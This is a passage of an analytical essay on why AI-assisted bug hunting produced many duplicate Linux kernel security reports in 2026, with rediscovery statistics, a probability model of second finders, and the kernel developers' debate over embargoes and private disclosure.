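The causes so far explain why different people eventually find the same bug, but not why they report it on the same day. The release of a new model could explain the timing, because it could start many searches at once. If a bug is slightly too hard for last month's models and a better one comes out, everyone who has been waiting to try it could find the bug that day.

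The timing suggests a link between new model releases and the reports. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page gives 5 February as the release date of Opus 4.6. According to Kroah-Hartman, the reports began to describe real bugs a few weeks later. The same page dates Opus 4.7 to 16 April, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists a version of that model from 23 April. On 6 May Tarreau said that duplicates had exploded over the last few weeks, and two days later Kroah-Hartman complained in particular about the past two weeks and the past two months.

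But AI companies release models so often that almost any busy period will come soon after a release. Tarreau was also seeing duplicates every day by the end of March, before either of the April models came out. A proper test would check whether duplicates bunch together in the days after each release. Only people with access to the private list's archive could run it.

Working habits could produce some of the same-day reports without any new model. Tarreau found that the most mail arrived on Tuesdays and Fridays. If two people find the same bug at different times during the week but both report it on Friday, the security team will receive both reports that day.

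### Tarreau's trial with a local model

On 8 May Joshua Peisach, who was following the discussion of the new rules, objected that few people knew about an AI-found bug until somebody announced it, and compared it to a needle in a haystack. Tarreau replied that he had asked a language model running on his own computer to look for one class of bug across the kernel's whole networking directory. Without any hint about it, the model found a bug that somebody had recently made public. He concluded that when a model finds a bug, others can find it with a model too, and somebody may already be using it.

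The trial rules out some possible explanations. Tarreau and the person who first reported the bug need not have used the same commercial service, and Tarreau had not pointed the model to a particular file or a recent patch. The trial also supports the first premise, since he needed neither a restricted model nor a large company's computers.

It was still one trial with one known success. Tarreau did not say which model he used, how many times he ran it, or how many false alarms it gave. He also narrowed the search a great deal by choosing the class of bug and the networking code, and someone who reads the security list's mail every day may choose better than an outsider. So the trial shows that an ordinary model can repeat a recent discovery, but not how often it will.

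Tarreau (2026) had argued more broadly on the oss-security list on 29 April that a researcher's determination matters more than the strength of the model, because a patient person can run a small model several times and help it investigate further. In his view, bigger models just find things faster. The Pillow experiment gives this some support. Ten runs of gpt-5-mini together covered 97% to 99% of what each of three newer OpenAI models reported in a single run. A run of the small model cost about $161, and a run of GPT-5.5 about $900. However, the IBM system had already broken the work into small, specific questions, which are easier for a small model than an open-ended search.

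### Whether findings spread through training

Kroah-Hartman offered a separate explanation on 8 May, in an email that Tarreau quoted in his reply. He wrote that all modern language models feed their output back into the model for future runs, which makes the data "totally public". On this account, the bug would enter the model's data through the first finder's session and then appear in the model's output for the next person. Jeremy Stanley, who helps run OpenStack's vulnerability team, had raised the same worry on the oss-security list ten days earlier. He assumed this would take some time and asked how long.

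The providers' terms support part of the claim. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless they opt out. By default, it does not train on data from business customers or from people who use its models through the API, the interface that programmers use to connect their own software. Anthropic's *Data usage* page says that the company similarly trains on consumer accounts, including their coding sessions, when the user has left the relevant setting on, and does not train on commercial accounts unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds an exception, which is that the company may use consumer conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. A search for exploitable bugs could well be flagged, but that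 training is meant to detect misuse.

"All" is therefore too broad. Some bug hunters probably do contribute their sessions to training, but a script that uses the API contributes nothing by default, and neither does a model that runs entirely on the researcher's own machine, as Tarreau's does.

Training is also too slow to explain the duplicates. GPT-5.5's training data ends on 1 December 2025, nearly five months before its 23 April version. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a January cutoff for both Opus 4.7, which came out in mid-April, and Opus 4.8, which came out at the end of May. A company could perhaps add some users' conversations after the main cutoff, but it would still have to finish training the model, test it and release it before anyone else could benefit. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 could have learned this way about a bug found in May.

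Greg Dahlman replied to Stanley that the private lists allow an embargo of at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a model. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for training to be the main concern. He also doubted that providers were sharing stored data between customers, because they would have to keep out malicious prompts.

The delay may shrink. Claude Opus 5, released later in the year, has a cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A model like that could in principle have learned from a private session in the spring. But the kernel's developers usually fix a reported bug within days, so they would probably have published the fix before such a model was available. One discovery is more likely to influence later searches through public fixes, since a model can learn a pattern from them and look for it elsewhere.

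Kroah-Hartman added that even if the companies did not train on the output, outside companies were at least monitoring it. Monitoring could let others learn about a bug, but it would not make a second researcher's tool report it. Two reports can arrive on the same day just because two people searched the same code with capable models.

### How much repeated runs vary

The same model doesn't always give the same answer on the same code, so Torvalds's second premise needs further support. A model normally generates each piece of its output partly at random, and which function it examines early on affects everything that follows.

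*Agentic Security* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that two runs of a search match at every step. If a search involves L random decisions, and each has at most a κ chance of coming out the same in a second run, the chance that they all match is at most κ^L. With 500 decisions, each 99% likely to repeat, that chance is below 1%. But two searches can reach the same bug by different routes. One might start where the kernel frees a piece of memory, and the other where it uses that memory again.

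In the Pillow experiment, Wu and colleagues ran gpt-5-mini ten times on the same 8,115 places with the same instructions. Each run reported between 125 and 147 bugs, with 243 different ones in total. Of these, 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. The researchers had not checked most of the reports by running the code, so some of the 243 were probably false alarms.

Tal and colleagues also saw models repeat some findings more reliably than others. Of 158 findings that matched the Snyk Code reference, the models reported 134 in all five repeats. Of 161 extra findings, they reported only 22 every time and 80 just once. Scoring explains part of the difference. A finding could match the reference if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong place, while an extra finding had to name the same file and line each time to count as the same. Results varied more in *Evaluating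 LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), where no model behaved consistently over three repeats, though Gemini came close. For some of the others, finding the known vulnerability was comparable to a coin flip.

All these experiments used programs much smaller than the kernel, and none compared people who had chosen their own prompts. Still, they suggest that almost any competent search will find some bugs, while many others will turn up only occasionally. Even the occasional ones can produce duplicates. If a bug appears in one run out of ten and a hundred people each make one run, about ten of them will find it.

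### How fuzzers compare

Kernel developers had already seen a milder version of this problem with fuzzers, programs that feed other software many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Google's syzkaller tests the kernel with long sequences of system calls, the requests that ordinary programs make to the kernel. Its inputs are partly random, so two users will run different tests, but both will tend to find the easily reached bugs first.

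Duplicate findings from fuzzers are easier to manage in some ways. Google runs the fuzzer syzkaller continuously through a service called syzbot, which posts its findings publicly, so other people can see what it has already found. A crash also leaves a fairly standard record of where the kernel failed, which helps software group similar crashes. But two AI-written reports may explain the same bug in quite different words.

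Language models can also look for bugs that a fuzzer would miss. As Wu and colleagues point out, a fuzzer has to reach the faulty code and then detect that something is wrong. That works for many memory errors but not for a missing permission check, because the kernel keeps running normally after allowing access it should have refused. A model can find the missing check by reading the code, if it looks in the right place. The user has more influence over where a model looks than over a fuzzer's random inputs, and so has a better chance of finding a bug that other people have not found.

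### When someone else is less likely to find the same bug

Tarreau called Torvalds's claim only 99.9% true, a figure he did not calculate, to leave room for luck and for the rare case in which the user had helped the model "and not the opposite". He did not think most people writing to the security list were in this position, unless, he joked, they were all doing the same exceptional thing.

Someone might download the current kernel, open a popular coding agent and ask it to find memory bugs in the networking code. Each of these is the most common choice. If a new model came out that morning, other people are probably making the same request that day. Random variation between runs might still produce an unusual finding, but the person cannot tell from the result alone that it is unusual.

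A researcher who spends six weeks studying how two subsystems share a buffer is less likely to duplicate someone else's report. The model might rule out a suspicious function on the assumption that a lock protects it, when the researcher knows that one rarely used path skips the lock. The researcher can correct the model, have it follow that path, and write a test that triggers the bug. Someone else would need the same suspicion, or a lucky run, to find it. In the wolfSSL test, every system missed the same 21 of the 64 vulnerabilities. Four of these were in files that the tools could not read. Another involved an encryption value that must never repeat from one message to the next, a rule that the IBM system could not check by looking at one function call at a time. A person who knew the rule could have told a model to check it.

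Even so, six weeks of work is poor evidence that nobody else has found the bug, because another person may have reached the same line by a shorter route. The researcher would make a better case by pointing to a step that a standard search was unlikely to include, such as using the knowledge about the lock.

Dahlman thought it mattered whether somebody had found a bug with a small model on a Mac Mini or Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos models, which have found vulnerabilities in many projects. Outsiders cannot repeat such a search exactly, so the first premise does not strictly hold.

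People may not need to repeat a search exactly to find the same bugs. The wolfSSL test included nine vulnerabilities from Anthropic's Mythos disclosure programme, and systems running on other companies' generally available models together reported eight, missing only the repeated encryption value. Both systems that used Claude Opus 4.8 missed all nine, so finding them took more than access to a strong model. The test also used old code with a known list of vulnerabilities, and the IBM system's two versions produced 103 and 70 reports that somebody would have had to sort through.

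Access to a model may not stay restricted for long either. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public alongside the restricted Mythos 5, and both use the same underlying model, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*. Fable 5 may refuse some requests that Mythos 5 accepts, so its users cannot necessarily run the same searches. But someone who found a kernel bug with a restricted model that spring could not assume that nobody else would be able to find it by summer.

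## How likely it is that someone else has already found the bug

The duplicates on the security list show that different people find the same bugs. Torvalds's third premise is the stronger claim that someone else has *probably* found any given AI-found bug. People who find a bug and tell nobody leave no record, so researchers have mostly counted second reports rather than all rediscoveries. The rates they find depend on which bugs they include, whose reports they can see, and how long they wait for a second report.

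### Rediscovery rates before AI tools

Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* that rediscovery was too rare to matter. He thought a large program contains so many bugs that an attacker is unlikely to come across the one a well-meaning researcher has just reported. Ozment tested this in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. The bulletins covered 288 vulnerabilities and credited a reporter for 182 of them. For 14 of those 182 (7.7%), two or three people had independently reported the same vulnerability. To rule out people who had worked together, Ozment checked the reporters' announcements and emailed the reporters.

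He stopped counting reports of each vulnerability when Microsoft published the patch. For the 14 rediscovered vulnerabilities, the patch came 43 to 758 days after the earliest report he could date. He considered the 7.7% rediscovery rate an underestimate, partly because Microsoft might not have credited every later reporter.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a more secretive collection, which Federal Times described as more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016 of the kind that governments might want to keep for spying. Of these, 40% were still unknown to the public. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) defines the collision rate as the percentage of vulnerabilities that someone independently discovers and discloses in a given period. Other people had discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile after a year, according to the RAND text that Threatpost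 quoted.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from four programs and found that 12.7% had a second independent reporter. It included only serious vulnerabilities and counted each one once, however many duplicates it had. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352). Only 2 of 57 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library, had a second reporter. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

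### Why the three rates differ

The studies covered different kinds of bugs. Someone who keeps a vulnerability for spying wants it to stay unknown, so a private stockpile probably contains many bugs that are hard to find. Many people search Chrome for bugs to earn rewards, and its records include the easy bugs as well as the hard ones.

The two studies also counted different events. RAND counted a second discovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues could also see second reports that had stayed private, and they counted Google's own automated fuzzer as a finder if an outsider had found the same bug. They included people who had used the same tool, since attackers can use it too. But OpenSSL's records showed only shared credit, not merged duplicates, which may help explain its low rate of rediscovery.

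Small decisions about how to count duplicates changed the rates noticeably. The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels, some of which marked repeat reports from one person or from Google's testing system. The rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points after they checked the records by hand and added newly opened ones.

The chance that someone else finds the bug also depends on how much time passes. RAND's rate was below 1% for periods of up to 90 days. Ozment and Herr's team counted until the bug or its patch became public, rather than over a fixed period.

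Ablon, Herr and colleagues noted in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that a low rate can occur either because the program has so many bugs that two people seldom pick the same one, or because its bugs are hard to find. All these rates are far below half, so before AI tools, a person who assumed that somebody else was about to report the same bug would usually have been wrong.

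### The chance of a second finder

AI tools have made it easy for many more people to search, and a simple formula shows how much that matters. Suppose n people search the same code and each has a probability p of finding a particular bug. One of them has found it. Each of the others misses it with probability 1 − p, so all n − 1 of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^(n − 1). The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

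1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1).

Even if 99 other people each have only a 1% chance of finding the bug, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63%, assuming they search independently.

The formula treats the searches as independent. Ozment, in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, criticised other researchers for assuming this about vulnerability discovery, and people who use the same few models plainly don't search independently. We can allow for this by giving different bugs different values of p. If everyone's tools are good at finding the same kind of bug, those bugs have a high p and the rest have a low one.

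### Why a bug you have just found is not a typical bug

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a program has 1,000 bugs and 100 people search it. Easy bugs make up 10% of the total, and each searcher has a 5% chance of finding any given one (p = 0.05). The other 90% are hard, and each searcher's chance of finding a given one is 0.1% (p = 0.001).

For an easy bug, the chance that at least one of 99 other people finds it is 1 − 0.95^99, or 99.4%. For a hard bug, it is 1 − 0.999^99, or 9.4%. If you pick a bug at random from the whole program, you have a 10% chance of picking an easy one, so the overall chance is

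0.10 × 99.4% + 0.90 × 9.4% = about 18%.

But you don't pick bugs at random when you search. You should expect to find 5 of the 100 easy bugs (100 × 0.05) and 0.9 of the 900 hard ones (900 × 0.001). Of every 5.9 bugs you find, 5 are easy, which is 84.7%. For a bug you have just found, the chance that someone else finds it too is

0.847 × 99.4% + 0.153 × 9.4% = about 86%.

Easy bugs account for most discoveries even though most bugs in the example are hard to find, just as crowded buses can carry most passengers even if most buses are nearly empty. If all 1,000 bugs were equally hard to find and you still found 5.9 on average, the chance that someone else had already found a bug would be only 44%, whether you picked the bug at random or found it yourself.

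The result also depends on how many people are searching:

| People searching | Chance that someone else finds a random bug | Chance that someone else finds a bug you have found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 31% |
| 20 | 8% | 53% |
| 100 | 18% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 94% |

With 1,000 people searching, even a hard bug that you have found has about a 63% chance of having another finder.

Using an unusual method makes it less likely that someone else has found the same bug. Suppose 99 other people use the ordinary method, and yours is ten times as good as theirs at finding hard bugs but no better at finding easy ones. Easy bugs then make up a smaller share of what you find, and the chance that someone else has also found a given bug you find falls from 86% to about 42%. If you can find hard bugs as readily as easy ones, it falls to 18%, the same as for a random bug. If you find only hard bugs,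 it is 9%. Tarreau's exception for people who do something unusual with the tools therefore makes sense, although people can easily misjudge how unusual their method is.

The 86% also includes people who find the bug after you do. The chance that somebody found it before you is lower. The 100 people make about 590 discoveries, but these cover only about 185 different bugs. The other 405 discoveries, or 69%, are of bugs that somebody had already found. If everyone reported every bug they found and nobody fixed any, the same share of reports would be duplicates.

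### Whether real bugs divide into easy and hard ones

The example works only if some bugs are much easier to find than others. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 95 vulnerabilities that an AI system had already found in eight open-source projects. The researchers work for AISLE, the company that built the system. They gave ten inexpensive language models the vulnerable files without saying what was wrong, and ran each model four times. Another model then judged whether each finding matched the known vulnerability in both cause and effect.

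The best model found 65 of the 95 again, or 68%. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 vulnerabilities and missed the same 11. Their individual scores in that test ranged from 38 to 65. If their successes had been spread at random among the 95 vulnerabilities, we would expect all ten models to find fewer than one in common, and to miss fewer than one in common. So some bugs are consistently easier to find than others, at least for models like these.

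The median model rediscovered 81% of the JavaScript vulnerabilities but only 31% of those in C, the kernel's main language. Nine of the 11 vulnerabilities that every model missed were in C. The test was easier than a real search in one important way, because Simecek and colleagues told each model which files to read. Someone searching the whole kernel has to find the right file first.

Even with the right file, a bug can be very hard to find again. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three other models on six bugs that they linked to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Each model had three attempts at each bug, and only six of the 54 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 had five of those successes, including all three of its attempts at a FreeBSD bug in which the code copied data into a 128-byte space and let an attacker choose the data's length.

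One of the six bugs was in the Linux kernel, and all nine attempts to find it failed, although the file had only 518 lines. The bug was in futexes, which programs use to build locks. The kernel can move a waiting program from one futex to another, but it didn't check that both had the same settings, which could make it use freed memory elsewhere in the futex code. To find the bug, a model had to connect the missing check to code outside the file, and the models in this test tended to pick other suspicious-looking lines nearby.

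These results are a reason not to assume that every AI-found bug is common knowledge, but they don't show that only one person has found the futex bug. If each attempt has a one-in-20 chance of success, nine failures are still quite likely, yet a hundred searchers would almost certainly find the bug more than once. Each attempt was also limited to 15 minutes of searching and 15 minutes of checking the result. The choice of models makes the test even less informative. David and Gervais call the Anthropic model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give for it is dated May 2025, almost a year before Opus 4.7 came out.

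The way people run a model can also change p a great deal. In its digest of 13 July, PentesterLab described how Eddie Zhang tried several tools on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An autonomous agent ran for almost 12 hours without finding the flaw, and the leading models found it only some of the time. A model on a local computer, with simple software that took it through the code file by file, found the flaw every time.

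### What share of the kernel's reports are duplicates

Tarreau's figures for the security list are about one duplicate a day among perhaps five to ten reports. That means 10 to 20% of reports are duplicates, well under half.

This percentage understates how many reporters had found the same bug as somebody else. If Ana reports a bug and Ben then reports it too, only Ben's report is a duplicate, but both found a bug that someone else also found. With one such pair a day, this is true of two of the day's five to ten reporters, or 20 to 40%.

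The kernel's figures can be compared with the older studies by calculating the share of different bugs that have a second report. One duplicate among five to ten reports leaves four to nine different bugs, one of which has a second report, so the share is 11 to 25%. That is close to the rates for Chrome and Android before AI tools, and below Bagnall's rough figure of a third for Samba. The kernel's figures are also closer to the illustrative example's result for ten searchers (about 17% duplicates) than to its result for a hundred (69%).

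That doesn't mean only ten people are searching the kernel, and the real rediscovery rate is probably higher than these figures. The share is uncertain because Tarreau's two numbers are from more than a month apart. At 20 reports a day, one duplicate a day would be only 5%.

People who find a bug and don't report it could matter much more. Suppose exactly two people find each bug, and each has an independent 50% chance of reporting it. Both would report 25% of the bugs, only one would report 50%, and neither would report the remaining 25%. Only a third of the reported bugs would have a duplicate report, even though two people had found every one. Some of the people who don't report may be attackers, and others may be researchers who haven't finished checking their results.

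Fast fixes also hide rediscoveries, because a person who searches the current code can't find a bug that has already been fixed. Microsoft took at least 43 days to patch the bugs in Ozment's list, while the kernel's developers usually merge a fix within days. Suppose 15% of bugs get a second report within five days. If second reports kept arriving at the same rate for 30 days, the share would reach 1 − 0.85^6, or 62%. In practice the rate would probably fall after the first few days, because the easiest bugs get their second reports early. Still, 15% in five days is a much higher rate than 15% in three months.

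Later accounts give no better number. Samuel (2026), in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, summarised an August talk in which Kroah-Hartman said that very similar reports very often arrived at almost the same time. This confirms that the problem continued through the summer, but "very often" could mean one report in ten or one in two.

Torvalds's third premise is therefore plausible for a bug found with a popular model and an obvious prompt, because such a bug is probably easy to find. The kernel's record doesn't establish the premise for AI-found bugs in general. A reporter can reasonably assume that somebody else has found the bug, but the numbers aren't strong enough to justify "almost by definition".

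### Using duplicates to estimate how many bugs remain

Duplicates can also help estimate how many bugs nobody has found yet. The method is called capture–recapture, and biologists use it to count fish. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and check what fraction have marks. If a quarter do, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

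To estimate how many bugs some code contains, two people search it separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 40 bugs, the other finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The second person has found 10 of the first person's 40, or a quarter. If the second person's 50 bugs are also about a quarter of all the bugs, the code contains about 200 (40 × 50 ÷ 10). The two lists contain 80 different bugs (40 + 50 − 10), so about 120 have not been found.

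This works only if a bug on one list is no more likely than any other bug to be on the second list. People with similar AI tools tend to find the same easy bugs, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The earlier example of easy and hard bugs shows how large the error can be. If a program has 100,000 bugs, 10,000 of them easy, each person would find about 590. Two people would have about 25 in common, nearly all of them easy. The calculation gives 590 × 590 ÷ 25, or about 14,000 bugs instead of 100,000, because it mainly estimates the number of easy bugs.

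*HoF-Bench* shows this blind spot in a case where the total is known. Across all their runs, the ten models found 85 of the 95 vulnerabilities, and their agreement about those 85 could not reveal the ten they all missed. Comparing an AI search with a different method, such as fuzzing or careful human review, would be better, although those methods can favour the same easy bugs too.

The security list's duplicates are even less suitable for estimating how many bugs are left. The reporters haven't all searched the same version of the code, nobody knows how much each of them searched, and developers keep fixing bugs in the meantime. A high share of duplicates would show that many people are finding the same easy bugs, but many other bugs could remain.

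### Whether the kernel will run out of bugs

During the discussion of the new rules on 8 May, Joshua Peisach asked whether the practice of making AI-found bugs public could at least be temporary, since a codebase contains only "a finite number of bugs". Tarreau replied that the developers regularly update the guide as circumstances change, so they didn't need to decide that yet.

Peisach is right that the kernel contains a finite number of bugs at any moment. If people fixed the easy ones and nothing else changed, rediscovery would become rarer. In the illustrative example, once the easy bugs are gone, when someone finds a hard bug there is only a 9% chance that any of 99 other people also finds it. The argument for treating AI-found bugs as public would then be much weaker.

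Older research gives some support to the idea that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities can shrink. Ozment traced the vulnerabilities found over thirty months in one version of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Two statistical models that fitted the data gave estimates of about 4 and 11 vulnerabilities remaining. He later replaced that analysis with a larger one, in which the supply shrank more slowly. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard bugs are to find in Chromium and Firefox. It also concluded that finding and patching vulnerabilities makes it harder for attackers to find them.

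But Ozment followed the bugs in one old version, and the kernel keeps changing. According to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026), developers made 19,671 changes for version 7.4, and the source had grown to 41.6 million lines. Many were fixes, but new code brings new bugs, and a fix can introduce one too. Tarreau hoped that developers were working through a backlog, but rgmoore replied that they would have to check new code just as thoroughly before merging it, or programmers would add more bugs while people cleared the old ones.

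Better models can also make hard bugs easy to find. In the example, a new model might raise the chance of finding some of the hard bugs from 0.1% to 5%. The total number of bugs would stay the same, but many people could then find the same ones, so duplicates would rise again.

By late August the kernel showed no sign of running out of bugs. The number of CVEs per release was still rising, and according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* it could reach about 2,000 if the trend continued. In November, according to *Le flot de correctifs Linux générés par l'IA atteint son apogée* (2026), Torvalds saw a more hopeful trend in BPF, where developers were merging fixes faster than new AI bug reports arrived. The queue of known bugs in that subsystem was therefore shrinking, but possibly only because the maintainers had become faster.

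According to Samuel's summary of Kroah-Hartman's August talk, he expected about 18 busy months. He compared language models with fuzzers and automated code checkers, which also found many bugs to fix at first. If he is right, the rush of easy discoveries will pass, though later than Peisach might have hoped.

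## Whether a bug found with AI is still a secret

Torvalds's fourth premise is that only secrecy justifies a private list. A bug can be secret from some people and not from others, so developers may still gain something by keeping it private even if somebody else has probably found it. Suppose two researchers have each reported the same bug in confidence. Most attackers still don't know about it, and they would learn about it from a public report.

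### Four meanings of "not secret"

People who say that an AI-found bug is not secret can mean any of the following:

- Anyone could find it. The source code and the tool are available to everybody, though perhaps nobody else has looked.
- Another reporter has found it, and has told the developers or means to.
- An attacker has found it, and is using it or saving it for later.
- It is widely known, because somebody has described it in public.

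Torvalds's phrase "by definition" is justified only in the sense that anyone could find the bug, because one person has already found it with an ordinary tool. The other three meanings concern what people have done, so they need evidence. A duplicate report shows that another reporter has found the bug. Showing that an attacker has found it is much harder, because attackers try to leave no trace.

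When Tarreau described his trial with a local model, he treated finding a bug with AI as proof only that a model can find it. He considered it a good indication, but not proof, that someone else will find it too.

There can be a large gap between another finder and an attacker. In the earlier example with 100 searchers, each had a 5% chance of finding a given easy bug, and the chance that at least one of the other 99 would find it was 99.4%. Suppose that each of those 99 people also has a 5% chance of being an attacker. The chance that at least one attacker finds the bug is then

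1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)^99 = about 22%.

For a hard bug, which each searcher has a 0.1% chance of finding, it is about 0.5%. These numbers are invented, and real attackers may search harder than everyone else because they have more to gain. Still, even if a second searcher is almost certain to find a bug, attackers may be unlikely to know about it.

A private list keeps a bug from people who haven't found it, so it can still protect users unless the bug is already widely known.

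### Torvalds's email of 6 May and his older view

In a 6 May email, which Tarreau quoted in full, Torvalds argued that the only justification for a security list is that the bug is not public and "responsible disclosure" therefore applies. Responsible disclosure means telling the developers privately and giving them time to prepare a fix. Torvalds called the argument for it garbage when the discovery was mostly automated, and added that it was mostly a fiction in the first place.

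The aside shows that Torvalds had reasons besides AI. He had objected to secrecy long before language models could search source code. InternetNews' *Torvalds Criticizes Security Approaches* reported his views when Linux distributions coordinated security fixes on a closed list called vendor-sec. He said that delaying a fix was basically about making excuses, and that a closed list made reports more likely to get lost. He would have accepted a completely open list with no embargo, but admitted that this preference was extreme and that there had to be some middle ground.

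In July 2008, Torvalds (2008), in *[stable] Linux 2.6.25.10* wrote that he didn't embargo security fixes, because they were "just normal bugs". But he saw no reason to make it obvious how to trigger them, and he left exploit instructions out of his notes on changes partly because he expected curious university students to try them. He explained the same day that he considered fixing a bug in the public source code to be the disclosure.

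Some security researchers disliked this approach. The Pwnie Awards, which include mock prizes for failures in computer security, nominated him that year for lamest vendor response. *The 2008 Pwnie Nominee For Lamest Vendor Response* (2008) accused him of defending "silent patching", in which developers fix vulnerabilities without telling users that the fixes matter for security.

LWN readers had already made much of the current argument about AI in June 2008. In *Not so fast*, man_ls (2008) worried that publishing a vulnerability together with an exploit would endanger everyone who didn't update their kernel daily. PaXTeam replied that a finder never knows whether he is the first, and that if he isn't, the machines were already open to attack before he published. PaXTeam conceded that publication lets more people use the bug and may therefore increase the number of machines actually broken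 into.

PaXTeam's question applied to every bug, however people found it. Duplicates have since made it much more pressing for AI-found bugs, because in some cases the developers now know that more than one person found the same bug. But PaXTeam's concession still applies, that telling a thousand more attackers about a bug can do harm even if one already knows.

### The older exemption for scanners

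The May rule extends an exemption the kernel's guide already had for bugs that anyone could find again with a widely available scanner. Tarreau's patch of 9 May added "or use of AI-based tools" to the scanner example.

The exemption applied if others could easily run the scanner, even without evidence that anyone had. The developers had therefore already accepted that a bug can be too easy to find to be worth hiding. This is narrower than Torvalds's "by definition" claim, because it depends on how much effort the search takes.

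Joshua Peisach objected on 8 May that the person who found a bug with AI could, in theory, have found it without AI, so by Torvalds's logic the bug was already known. Taken literally, this argument would make every bug in open-source code public, since anyone can read the code. The scanner exemption avoids this result because the effort needed to find a bug also matters. A bug that takes an expert three months to find is much better hidden than one that anybody can find overnight for a few dollars, even though both are in public code.

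The exemption suits AI tools less well than it suits scanners. Two people who run the same conventional scanner with the same settings on the same code should normally get the same warnings. A language model's findings are less repeatable and depend more on the user. An AI tool is therefore most like a scanner when someone gives a popular model an obvious instruction, and least like one when used by the exceptional reporter whom Tarreau wanted to accommodate.

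### Whether embargoes still help

On 28 April, about a week before Torvalds's email, Jeremy Stanley asked the oss-security list whether there was still any point in embargoing vulnerabilities found with language models. He wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to assume others could easily discover them. He was thinking of both the risk of early disclosure and the number of reports his projects were receiving. He also wondered whether short embargoes would be enough, and thought developers shouldn't use language models to write a fix or an announcement for a bug still under embargo.

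Tarreau answered the next day that embargoes "now play against security". Renaud Allard quoted Tarreau's reasoning that users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem until the developers act. Allard added that embargoes had always been a very poor idea.

Greg Dahlman was less convinced that dropping embargoes would help. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* summarised his view that language models had made it far cheaper to find and report vulnerabilities, without making it correspondingly cheaper or faster to fix them. Shorter embargoes would not close that gap, because making a report public doesn't by itself reduce the time a maintainer needs to understand the bug and write a patch.

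Other projects appeared to be moving in the same direction as the kernel. On 20 May Alan Coopersmith, who works on Oracle's Solaris operating system, listed maintainers who seemed to agree with Stanley. He linked to Torvalds's announcement and to a presentation about BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, programs that translate internet names such as example.com into numerical addresses. But all these maintainers were coping with a flood of reports, so they had a reason to want less private work whether or not that made users safer.

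#### The exchange between ROI AI and Bachmeyer

Coopersmith's message drew an angry reply from someone posting only as ROI AI, who called it absurd to make AI-found issues public. ROI AI argued that private reports let open-source teams work more on their own schedule, while public ones put them under time pressure and help attackers. Jacob Bachmeyer argued the other side in the same thread.

Bachmeyer answered that keeping a secret also takes time. A maintainer working under embargo has to be careful about whom to ask for help and where to discuss the code, which can delay the patch. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on who else has run the same tool. An honest person would send the project a duplicate report, but an attacker, Bachmeyer wrote, may be breaking into machines while the developers carefully maintain the embargo. The developers can't tell which kind of person has found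 the bug, so he thought they should assume an attacker has and fix it in public.

This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty if public work is faster and does little to help other attackers. Bachmeyer gave reasons to expect public work to be faster, but no measurements. He also said little about attackers who would first learn of the bug from the report, the group ROI AI was worried about.

Their positions came closer on 22 May, when ROI AI accepted that developers could reasonably work on a change in public if they left out the sensitive details. ROI AI still considered it careless to publish the vulnerability report itself. Many kernel fixes already reach the public mailing lists without an explanation of what an attacker could do.

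Bachmeyer also suggested treating a duplicate report as a signal to end an embargo and hurry the fix. Developers could keep the first report private and move the work into the open when a second person reported the same flaw. They would then be acting on evidence about that particular bug rather than a general assumption about bugs found with AI. But they would still have to receive and compare both reports in private, which is the work Torvalds wanted to eliminate. They would also get no signal if an attacker found the bug and kept quiet.

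#### Peisach's objection and the missing reproducer

Peisach argued for secrecy to the kernel's developers. He said a public report would reveal an AI-found bug known to a handful of people to a much larger audience, and that the added attention would create more chances for somebody to exploit it.

Tarreau replied that criminals were probably already using such bugs and might have had them for weeks or months. He also stressed that people should stop publishing proofs of concept (code that demonstrates an attack). This would slow down "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's programs. He said they do the most damage because they cause harm with bugs they don't need.

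Tarreau's claim about criminals would answer Peisach if it were true of most AI-found bugs, but he gave no example of an attack that began before a report. His evidence was duplicate reports and his own trial with a local model, which show how easy the bugs are to find.

The advice about reproducers is a more direct answer, since it would reduce the harm Peisach feared. Kroah-Hartman also said that a full reproducer should stay private, while a general report that a bug exists could go to the public lists. The rule the developers adopted in May makes the same distinction.

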